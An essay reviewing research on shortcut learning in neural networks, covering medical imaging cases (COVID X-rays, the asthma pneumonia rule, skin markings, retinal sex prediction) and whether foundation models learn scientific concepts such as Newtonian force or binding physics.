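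A test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in X-rays from new hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the beam had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospitals, a network could score well at both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. Their experiments make this plausible, but they did not measure how much of the performance the networks kept in Spain came from shortcuts.

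Branwen asked for examples of deployed systems, and these networks were not deployed. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and it gives shortcut learning as a major reason. As far as this evidence shows, the harm was that many researchers spent the first year of the pandemic on models that doctors could not use.

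Another study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, gives Branwen some support. It used networks to check whether image sharpness or contrast alone could separate positive from negative X-rays. They could in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Careful collection can evidently remove some shortcuts, but a check for sharpness and contrast cannot rule out others, such as the position of the shoulders.

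### Whether the problem has shrunk

It is unclear whether the problem has shrunk since 2020. *RoentMod* still describes poor performance on unfamiliar data as one reason hospitals have been slow to adopt networks that read chest X-rays. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in a large pretrained model can spread to every system built on it. Both papers present these statements as reasons for a new tool, not as measurements of a trend.

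Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that their COVID-19 network had an AUC of 0.76 on the first set of patients from one institution and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a longer period. This drop alone does not show that the network used a shortcut, because the virus and the patients also changed between 2020 and 2022. To establish a trend, researchers would have to test older and current models at the same outside hospitals and find out which features each model used.

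The usual diagnostics may also be less reliable than Branwen hoped. *Mask of Truth* tested how hiding different parts of medical images affected networks' accuracy. It found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of any in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. The paper cautions that a shortcut could still be present in the eye photographs, because a heat map can highlight the correct region even when the network is using the wrong feature within it.

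### Beer, beans and knees

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which should have been impossible. The X-rays came from a large study of arthritis. According to ZME Science, the networks were right 73% of the time about beer and 63% about beans.

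Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers as saying that the models "are not uncovering a hidden truth" about beer and knees. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* lists differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers among the cues that such networks use. In a separate paper, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between the clinical centres, so identifying the centre would also help a network predict things about the patient. People's diets could easily differ between centres too.

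The researchers tried to remove such cues, with little success. Hill explains that a network prevented from using one cue will learn another that it had previously ignored. A repair that depends on identifying the shortcut may therefore only lead the network to use another.

The knee experiment is better evidence about the risk of false discoveries than about failure in new conditions. Some of the cues might work elsewhere. If men and women differ in how often they avoid beer, for example, a network that could tell their knees apart would do better than chance in many hospitals, but a researcher who took this as evidence that beer affects the knee would still be wrong. Hill says that the burden of proof "just goes way up" when researchers use such models to look for new patterns in medicine.

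### The asthma rule

The best-known medical case differs from all of these because the pattern was true. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

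Another program in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. The abstract of a 2017 AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, gives a more tentative explanation. Doctors thought the pattern was probably real, and asthma patients probably also sought care sooner because they pay attention to their breathing.

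Some invented numbers show the danger. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care and 25% die at home, while 11% of all pneumonia patients die. If nearly all the asthma patients in the records received intensive care, a model will learn the first of these figures, but the hospital needs the second:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) \approx 0.05, \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\, do(\text{send home})) = 0.25.$$

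The term $do(\text{send home})$ means that the hospital sends the patient home regardless of what it would otherwise have done. A model that predicts 5% is right about the patients in the records. If a hospital uses that prediction to decide whom to send home, it withdraws the treatment that made the prediction true.

A larger or more varied test would not have exposed this fault. Doctors at other hospitals also treat asthma patients intensively, so the rule would probably have held there. A model that ignored the rule would, if anything, have scored slightly worse on the records.

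The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received special care, the networks might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because, although it had learned the same asthma pattern, they could correct it by changing a single weight.

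Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. They used a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $y$ records whether the patient died, $g$ converts the probability of death into a score, and each $f_j$ is a curve that a doctor can inspect. The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It learned that asthma lowers risk, but an expert can delete or redraw that term. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. They had not set out to look for either pattern. Reading the model helped them find terms that might need repair, but they could not determine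 from the model alone which ones were errors.

In the talk slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) observes that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many asthma patients will die under the care they normally receive. The model predicts this correctly, so the feature that is dangerous in another use is sound here.

### Marks that doctors leave

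Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with a violet surgical marker. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how such marks affect a network that recognises melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, using three sets of images with 130 moles or melanomas each. The marks raised the network's melanoma scores and led it to classify more harmless moles as cancer, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019). The network was already approved as a medical device in Europe, so this case is closer than the others to the deployed system Branwen asked for.

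Branwen doubts that this shows a harmful bias. Collections of skin images normally include marked lesions, and a mark is a sign that a doctor was worried. If doctors mark melanomas more often than harmless moles, a network that uses the ink may be more accurate on real patients. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* also raises the possibility that doctors mark the more suspicious lesions. Branwen makes the same point about a skin-cancer network that reportedly treated rulers as a sign of malignancy, since dermatologists are unlikely to stop measuring the lesions that worry them. Adding ink to a picture shows that the network uses the ink, but only a trial in several hospitals would show whether this does harm.

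Whether the ink helps depends on who uses the network's answer. Suppose that 10% of the lesions in a clinic are melanomas, and that doctors mark 60% of the melanomas and 20% of the harmless moles. Of every 100 lesions, 6 are then marked melanomas and 18 are marked moles, so a marked lesion has a 25% chance of being a melanoma, compared with 10% for all lesions. It therefore makes sense for a network that sorts the clinic's pictures overnight to use the marks.

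Suppose a doctor marks a lesion, puts the probability at 25%, and then uses the network for a second opinion. The network detects the mark, multiplies the odds by three and reports a higher risk. If the doctor treats this as independent evidence, the odds rise from 1:3 to 1:1, or 50%, although the increase reflects only the doctor's own suspicion.

The opposite error can occur when a patient photographs a mole at home that no doctor has seen. In the clinic, 40% of melanomas and 80% of harmless moles have no mark, so the absence of a mark halves the odds of melanoma. The network would therefore lower the probability from 10% to about 5%, as if a doctor had examined the mole and found nothing worrying.

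Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube, so a network could learn to look for the tube. It might do well on X-rays that show the tube at every hospital in the world and still miss the emergency department patients who need the diagnosis because they have not yet received one.

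### When an unscientific feature does harm

A feature that is not part of medical or zoological knowledge does harm if its correlation with the label breaks, as can happen with hospital markers on X-rays. Testing at new sites can reveal this failure if the correlation is absent there. The feature can also do harm if someone acts on it as a cause, as a hospital would if it sent asthma patients home. Researchers need a trial or independent knowledge of the treatment's effects to detect this danger. Finally, a feature can do harm by copying a judgement that the model was supposed to replace or check. Researchers have to test a network on patients whom no doctor has yet assessed to find out whether it depends on ink or chest tubes.

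Outside these conditions, an irrelevant feature may be harmless or even useful, as asthma is to the insurer. This supports Branwen's view that a model can use an odd feature without failing. His argument that biased models generate their own corrections is weaker, at least in medicine, because it requires someone to notice the mistakes. If a network wrongly classifies a mole as cancerous, a surgeon removes it and a laboratory finds that it was harmless. But if the network classifies a melanoma as harmless, the patient may go home without a biopsy, and the clinic may add the picture to its records as another harmless mole.

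## Whether larger and more general models come to use scientific concepts

Most of the faulty classifiers described so far did one job and learned it from a few sources. Developers now often start from a foundation model, which they train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. That data probably includes wolves in summer and tanks in every kind of weather, so fewer shortcuts fit all of it. With enough data and tasks, the rules that still work might be the ones science also recognises.

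### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, conjecture that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the same world produces them for every network.

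Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Each new task rules out some of the ways a network could represent its input, so fewer remain for a network that must do many tasks. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to reach it. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, and they expect this tendency to grow with size.

The preference for simple solutions could also lead models away from scientific concepts. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, it led networks to classify vehicles by the digit pasted next to them, and networks that share the preference could all converge on the same shortcut. Adding tasks does not remove a shortcut. A model that has to name both breeds and seasons must represent the animal and the snow, and a wolf classifier built on it can still use the snow.

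To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues compared neighbours. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and two inputs are neighbours if their lists are similar. Let $N_k^a(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ according to network $a$, and $N_k^b(i)$ those according to network $b$. The agreement between the networks over $n$ inputs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^a(i)\cap N_k^b(i)|}{k},$$

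which is 1 if they always pick the same neighbours and 0 if they never share one.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to each other. Huh and colleagues then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models, although the highest score was only 0.16. This means that, of the ten nearest neighbours each network assigned to a picture, the two networks shared 1.6 on average, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement or major differences still to explain.

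They also worked out what certain networks would converge on in an idealised world, where every observation fully identifies the event behind it. These networks learn which observations tend to occur together. Apart from a constant, the similarity they assign to observations $a$ and $b$ approaches

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}.$$

Suppose one scene in ten contains snow, but half of all scenes with wolves do. The similarity of snow and wolf is then $\log(0.5/0.1) = \log 5 \approx 1.6$, while two unrelated things would score 0. A fully converged network would therefore place wolves near snow, which is accurate, since the two do occur together. But a model of what occurs together doesn't identify what makes an animal a wolf. Huh and colleagues make a similar point about social bias. They expect larger models to retain the biases in their data, but to reflect them more accurately instead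 of exaggerating them.

### Later tests of convergence

The evidence for agreement between vision and language models came from only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. In a collection that small, two networks may have the same nearest neighbour only because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million candidates. The share of the ten nearest neighbours that matched between vision and language models fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Agreement between two vision models or two language models stayed stable as the collection grew.

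A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, and agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, to 1% of its size. They conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model might find other cars in the same pose, while a language model given the caption might find captions about the same make of car. Telling wolves from huskies depends on fine differences, where agreement is weakest. Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend towards closer agreement levels off with recent language models.

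Other work questions how much of the measured similarity comes from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. On a common measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, it reports 0.864 for models with random, untrained weights and 0.612 for trained ones. Networks of similar design evidently resemble each other before training. The measure is disputed, though. Koepke and colleagues report that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) showed it to be sensitive to the size of the networks. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence for overall convergence, but the agreement between near neighbours remained.

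*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. What they are converging to is the important question for the wolf and tank cases. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the measured agreement may reflect spurious correlations, and that the convergence hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what a representation is about.

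### Shortcuts in foundation models for images

If general training led every model to the relevant features, different foundation models should rely on the same parts of a picture. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, using models that learn without category labels. CLIP learns to match pictures from the internet with their captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture. The researchers calculated which parts of two photographs led a model to treat them as similar.

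For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity score came largely from a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the truck. For photographs of fish, all the models responded to the people holding the fish and hardly at all to the fish. This is the same problem as the angler with the tench, but here it appears in general-purpose models before anyone trains a fish classifier.

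The researchers then trained simple classifiers on top of each model and changed the test pictures. For trucks, they added a logo to every picture, so a logo no longer indicated the type of truck. For fish, they kept only pictures with people and balanced the classes. The table shows the accuracies, with an ordinary network trained on labels for comparison.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with a logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
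|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

These losses are modest, and the classifiers still identified most of the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues found a worse failure in a COVID-19 detector they built with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, using the same kind of mixture of X-ray sources that DeGrave and colleagues had criticised. The detector's overall accuracy was 88.6%. It correctly classified all 45 test X-rays from the NIH, which were all negative, but wrongly reported COVID-19 in ten of the 25 negative X-rays that came from the same source as the positive ones. PubMedCLIP treated X-rays of infected patients as similar because they had similar text printed on them.

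Kauffmann and colleagues blame the learning method more than the data. Text in a picture often helps match the picture with its caption, so CLIP's training rewards attention to text. SimCLR and Barlow Twins train on random crops, and a person in the middle of the picture is usually enough to match two crops. This explanation fits the results, but CLIP also learned from captions that the other two did not have, so the comparison does not fully separate the method from the data.

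Flaws and repairs in a foundation model can both affect every system built on it. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, accuracy on the trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on the original pictures. This repair depended on first finding out that text was the problem. The experiment shows that broad training does not by itself remove shortcuts, but all of these models use a 50-layer design that is small by current standards, so it provides little evidence about much larger models.

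### A network that predicted orbits

Photographs make it hard to say exactly what a model should have learned. Planetary motion is easier, because physicists know the law. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The same law also covers falling objects and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits makes the same step from Kepler to Newton.

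They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

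To find out whether the network had learned more than the paths, Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe, which tests how a model generalises from a small amount of new data. If a model has learned Newton's mechanics and is then trained briefly on a new quantity, its predictions of that quantity in other cases should depend on masses, positions and velocities.

The probe is easiest to follow in another of their tests, where a walker moves along a line of five positions, starting at the first. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at the second position. The researchers assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each position, train the model briefly on 100 labelled sequences, and record its answers for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels. Write $\phi(x)$ for the true position at the end of sequence $x$, and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ for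 the model's answer after training on dataset $D$. The probe measures two probabilities:

$$P\big(\hat{m}_D(x)=\hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big), \qquad 1-P\big(\hat{m}_D(x)=\hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

A model that tracks the position will give the same answer to both example sequences, whatever the labels were, so the first probability will be high. The second probability detects a model that gives the same answer to everything. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

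For orbits, the new quantities were simple functions of the masses and of the planet's position and velocity relative to its sun. Vafa and colleagues compared the network's outputs with those of a simple model that received the masses, position and velocity directly. The network's outputs were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in nearly the same state.

They then trained the network to predict the force itself. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law that its predictions followed. They did this for five samples of the predictions and got five different laws, among them

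$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, so under them a planet would feel the same pull wherever it was. But symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the network probably wasn't computing the cosine of a cosine. The strange formulas are better evidence that its predictions did not follow any simple law. The method itself worked, because it recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the predictions came from the simple model that knew the masses and distances.

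### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of this failure to how Vafa and colleagues presented the positions to the network. Transformers usually work with tokens, which are separate symbols such as words. Vafa and colleagues therefore divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave each interval its own token. Before training, the network had no information that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501.

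A network without an accurate map of space cannot calculate the distance in Newton's law. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in the trained network's token values that matched the true coordinate. The best match they found had an $R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The network had learned roughly where things were, but points that were close together in space were often scattered in its map.

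They then studied a simpler task, predicting a wave in one dimension, to see what improves the map. With $V$ intervals and $D$ training tokens, the error was approximately

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about $2^{1.33/1.15} \approx 2.2$ times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 intervals, adding data helped much less as the training set approached 100 million tokens, whereas cutting the number of intervals to 128 greatly improved the map. Using more numbers per token hardly helped.

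The map problem disappears if the network receives the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up from one prediction to the next until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew away. When they added random noise to the positions during training, the network became more robust to its own errors and predicted orbits better than the token version at every training set size they tried.

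Even so, this network did not calculate forces as Newton did. Liu and colleagues infer that it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. When the network could see the last 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998), but the force less accurately ($R^2$ of about 0.9).

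They then let the network see only the current position and the one before it, which is enough in Newton's mechanics. Write $\mathbf{r}_t$ for the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ for the time between steps and $M$ for the mass of the sun. Then

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. For example, if a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with $GM = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.2$, has moved from $(0.980, -0.199)$ to $(1, 0)$, a straight line would take it to $(1.020, 0.199)$. The pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives $(0.980, 0.199)$, the true position to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has too little of the curve to fit an ellipse in the ordinary way, but it can calculate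 the pull instead. In this network, the $R^2$ for the force rose to about 0.999, and the $R^2$ for the dimensions of the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

This shows that a general-purpose network can learn to represent a force without a physicist writing the law into it. But Liu and colleagues took the restriction to two positions from the form of Newton's equations, so their design still drew on physics. The restriction also depended on all the suns in their simulation having the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' simulation, the masses varied tenfold. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its sun pulls, so the same network would have needed at least a third position to predict the orbits in that simulation.

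The network that saw 100 positions also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between the two networks by test score would choose the one that uses an ellipse. This resembles the invented example in which brightness predicted tanks better than shape did, but the ellipse is a valid scientific concept that works well for predicting undisturbed orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that represents the force could handle situations unlike any in its training data. This is plausible because Newton's law also applies to motion that isn't elliptical, but their main experiments measured predictions only for ordinary orbits.

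### Binding sites that should not bind

The question has practical consequences in chemistry. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, and co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the small molecule's position together. One such model is AlphaFold3, the successor to the AlphaFold2 model that Kieval discussed. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, it places the molecule within two ångströms (two ten-millionths of a millimetre) of its true position in 80.5% of cases on a standard test, and in 93.2% when the pocket is specified. The paper also notes a persistent concern that the training data may overlap with the test.

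Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether changing the pocket changed the predictions. They began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged parts of the pocket hold the strongly negative ATP in place. They replaced the 11 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that touch the ATP in three ways: with glycine, which removes the contacts; with phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky, oily rings; or with amino acids as unlike the originals as possible.

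All four co-folding models tested still put the ATP in the same place after the change to glycine. After the other changes, some models moved the ATP, but the models remained strongly biased towards the original pocket, and several predictions had physically impossible overlaps between atoms.

The researchers used detailed physical simulations to check which of the changes prevent binding. In the unaltered protein, the ATP was bound 61% of the time. With glycine it was still bound 42% of the time, because it kept some contacts with the protein's backbone and nothing blocked its way in. With either of the other changes it was never bound. So the models were not clearly wrong to leave the ATP in the glycine pocket, and the evidence against them comes from the other two changes.

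The models might have memorised CDK2 with ATP, which had been in their training data. Masters and colleagues therefore tested the protein MEK1 with a drug-like molecule, which none of the models had trained on. Three of the four models placed the molecule correctly and left it almost exactly where it was after every change to the pocket. The researchers then altered the pockets of 285 protein complexes and gave them to AlphaFold3. Under each kind of change, more than half of the molecules it had placed correctly stayed in the same position.

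Changes to the small molecule had more effect. Masters and colleagues added increasing numbers of methyl groups to glucose, which makes it bulkier and less able to bind. AlphaFold3 gradually moved the glucose out of the pocket, and another model, Chai-1, moved it out after the first group. In the simulations, binding fell from 91% to 6% after two groups. When the researchers changed ATP's charge from negative to positive, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 only partly moved it, even at the highest charge, and the other two models hardly moved it. Some of the models therefore respond to some physical changes, but not reliably.

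Masters and colleagues attribute this result to the models' input. Most co-folding models search a database for related proteins and known structures to use as additional input. Changing 11 amino acids in a long protein probably does not change which relatives the search finds, so most of the input stays the same. Relatives are good evidence about natural proteins, and biologists use them too. But they become a shortcut when the model is used on proteins that evolution has never produced, as is common in protein design.

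AlphaFold3 is more general than AlphaFold2, since it also handles drugs and DNA, but its designers removed some of the chemical knowledge they had built into AlphaFold2, including a training penalty for unrealistic chemical geometry. Masters and colleagues recommend putting more physics into future models, but they did not compare otherwise identical models with and without physical constraints, so their results do not show that this would work.

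### Scale, data and built-in structure

The orbit experiments come closest to separating the influences, and in this small area of physics, structure mattered more than data. Vafa and colleagues' network did not learn an accurate map of space from twenty billion training tokens, but entering the coordinates differently made learning one unnecessary. Whether the network then represented an ellipse or a force depended on how much of the past it had access to. Vafa and colleagues also cite work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into it.

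Structure may not matter more than data everywhere. In these simulations, an ellipse and a force predict the same orbits, so more orbits of the same kind cannot favour the force, just as more photographs from the same photographer could not have favoured the shape of the tank. Data of a different kind, such as the paths of comets that pass close to a large planet, might favour the force. Broad training helps when it adds cases where the rival rules give different predictions. People can also only build in structure they already know, which is a serious limit if the aim is to discover something new.

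### Whether a missing concept is absent or only unused

A network might fail the inductive bias probe because it has no information about the underlying concept, or because it has the information but does not rely on it in the new task. The Waterbirds networks, for example, had information about the birds but often relied on the background instead.

Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello suggest that the probe can miss information of this kind. They trained networks on lists of moves, without showing them the board, and nearly all of the moves the networks then predicted were legal. On the probe, the pre-trained transformer was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for the same board (0.703 against 0.708) and worse at telling different boards apart (0.624 against 0.843). But when the researchers trained both to identify which colour had more pieces,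 the pre-trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Learning the moves had given the pre-trained transformer information closely related to the board, even though it did not generalise from the board when it had only 100 examples.

This is partly because the networks were first trained only to predict a legal next move, which does not require knowing the whole board. Different boards can allow the same moves, and Vafa and colleagues found that the networks were more likely to confuse such boards than boards that allowed different moves. When they then trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

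Liu and colleagues' evidence has the opposite weakness, because they read the force from the network's activity without testing whether the network uses it. Testing this would require changing the force inside the network and checking whether the planet's predicted path changes accordingly. They also acknowledge that their method, like the one used to study the pendulum network, requires knowing what to look for.

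Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large language models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described the planet as orbiting a sun but did not label the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had learned from a great deal of writing about physics and could almost certainly have stated Newton's law, but they failed to recognise that it applied. Repeating the test with the numbers labelled as forces would show how much of the error came from this failure, and newer models might not need the label.

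## How an unfamiliar feature can be tested and become scientific knowledge

Liu and colleagues could look for a force inside their network because Newton had already described one. When a model does something that no expert can do, researchers have no such description and must work back from the model's success to a property that they can name, measure and explain. They have partly done this with photographs of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye.

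### Telling men's eyes from women's

Ophthalmologists examine retinal photographs for signs of disease. When Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested 26 of them for *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, the doctors did no better than chance at telling from a photograph whether the patient was a man or a woman. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a neural network that made the same distinction with an AUC of 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5.

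Nobody knew how the network made its prediction. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) complain that Poplin's group had not shared the network, and that its heat maps highlighted only the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. Their colleagues suggested explanations ranging from the thickness of the nerve to traces of mascara. If the network had relied on mascara, it would have been using a shortcut, much like identifying the hospital from metal tokens in chest X-rays.

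Other groups repeated the result with their own networks. Dieck and colleagues got 82.9% of photographs right on UK Biobank, a large British health study that had also supplied some of Poplin's pictures. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, got 86.5% right on the same source and 78.6% on 252 photographs from another site. The drop is probably not due to chance, but the network kept most of its ability at the new site. Accuracy there was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea. This suggests that the network relies on the fovea but does not prove it, since disease can change other parts of the picture too.

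Dieck and colleagues then tested a possible mechanism. A woman normally has two X chromosomes, and each of her cells shuts one down at random, so her retina might be a patchwork that a network could detect. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore no patchwork. If the network had depended on the patchwork, it should have classified their photographs as male. Instead, it classified 33 of the 36 as female, and the researchers dropped the idea.

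To find out which parts of the image the network used, the researchers moved a grey square across each of 120 photographs and recorded how the score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc changed the score strongly in 80% of them, and covering the centre of the retina did so in about half. The researchers marked the disc and the fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the positions, sizes and distances overlapped too much between the sexes to explain the result. They then looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and confidently, and noticed a difference in the blood vessels. On average, the main vessels leave the disc at a narrower angle in women than in men.

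A Japanese group had reached the same feature in a different way. They knew from MRI scans that women's eyeballs are shaped more like a rugby ball, which brings the upper and lower vessels closer together. They measured vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it, and combined these in a logistic regression to predict sex. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of 0.779 for young adults. Women's discs were more oval than men's, their retinas were greener and bluer, and their upper artery ran closer to the fovea.

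The agreement on vessel angles is good evidence that they are related to sex, because one group started from anatomy and the other from the mistakes a network made when a grey square covered part of a photograph. The two groups disagreed about colour. Dieck and colleagues found no difference, but they had subtracted a blurred copy from each photograph, which removes broad variations in colour much as Philco's preprocessing removed absolute brightness. Networks trained with and without this step agreed on few enough photographs that Dieck and colleagues think colour does contain information about sex.

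### What the measurements leave out

The known differences do not account for everything the networks do. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) predicted sex from 42 measurements of each eye in 1,653 residents, aged 40 or over, of a Japanese island. They contrast their AUC of 0.804 with Poplin's 0.97. (They call both figures accuracies. If the scores of men and women follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.80 means about 73% of photographs are classified correctly, and 0.97 means about 91%.) The two figures come from different people and cameras, so missing features may not explain the whole gap. Still, Yamashita and colleagues conclude that their measurements may not capture all the differences, and they call the features behind the networks' predictions elusive.

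People who learn the vessel rule also fall well short of the networks. Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online that explained the rule, gave 50 practice photographs with answers, and then tested people on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54%, slightly better than guessing, and the best reached about 70%. Ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. Delavari and colleagues had more success teaching their features to 26 ophthalmologists, whose scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations. That is a very large effect by the usual conventions, but it measures the gain relative to the spread of scores, so it can't be used to work out how many photographs the doctors got right. If their scores were close together, a modest gain would produce an effect this large.

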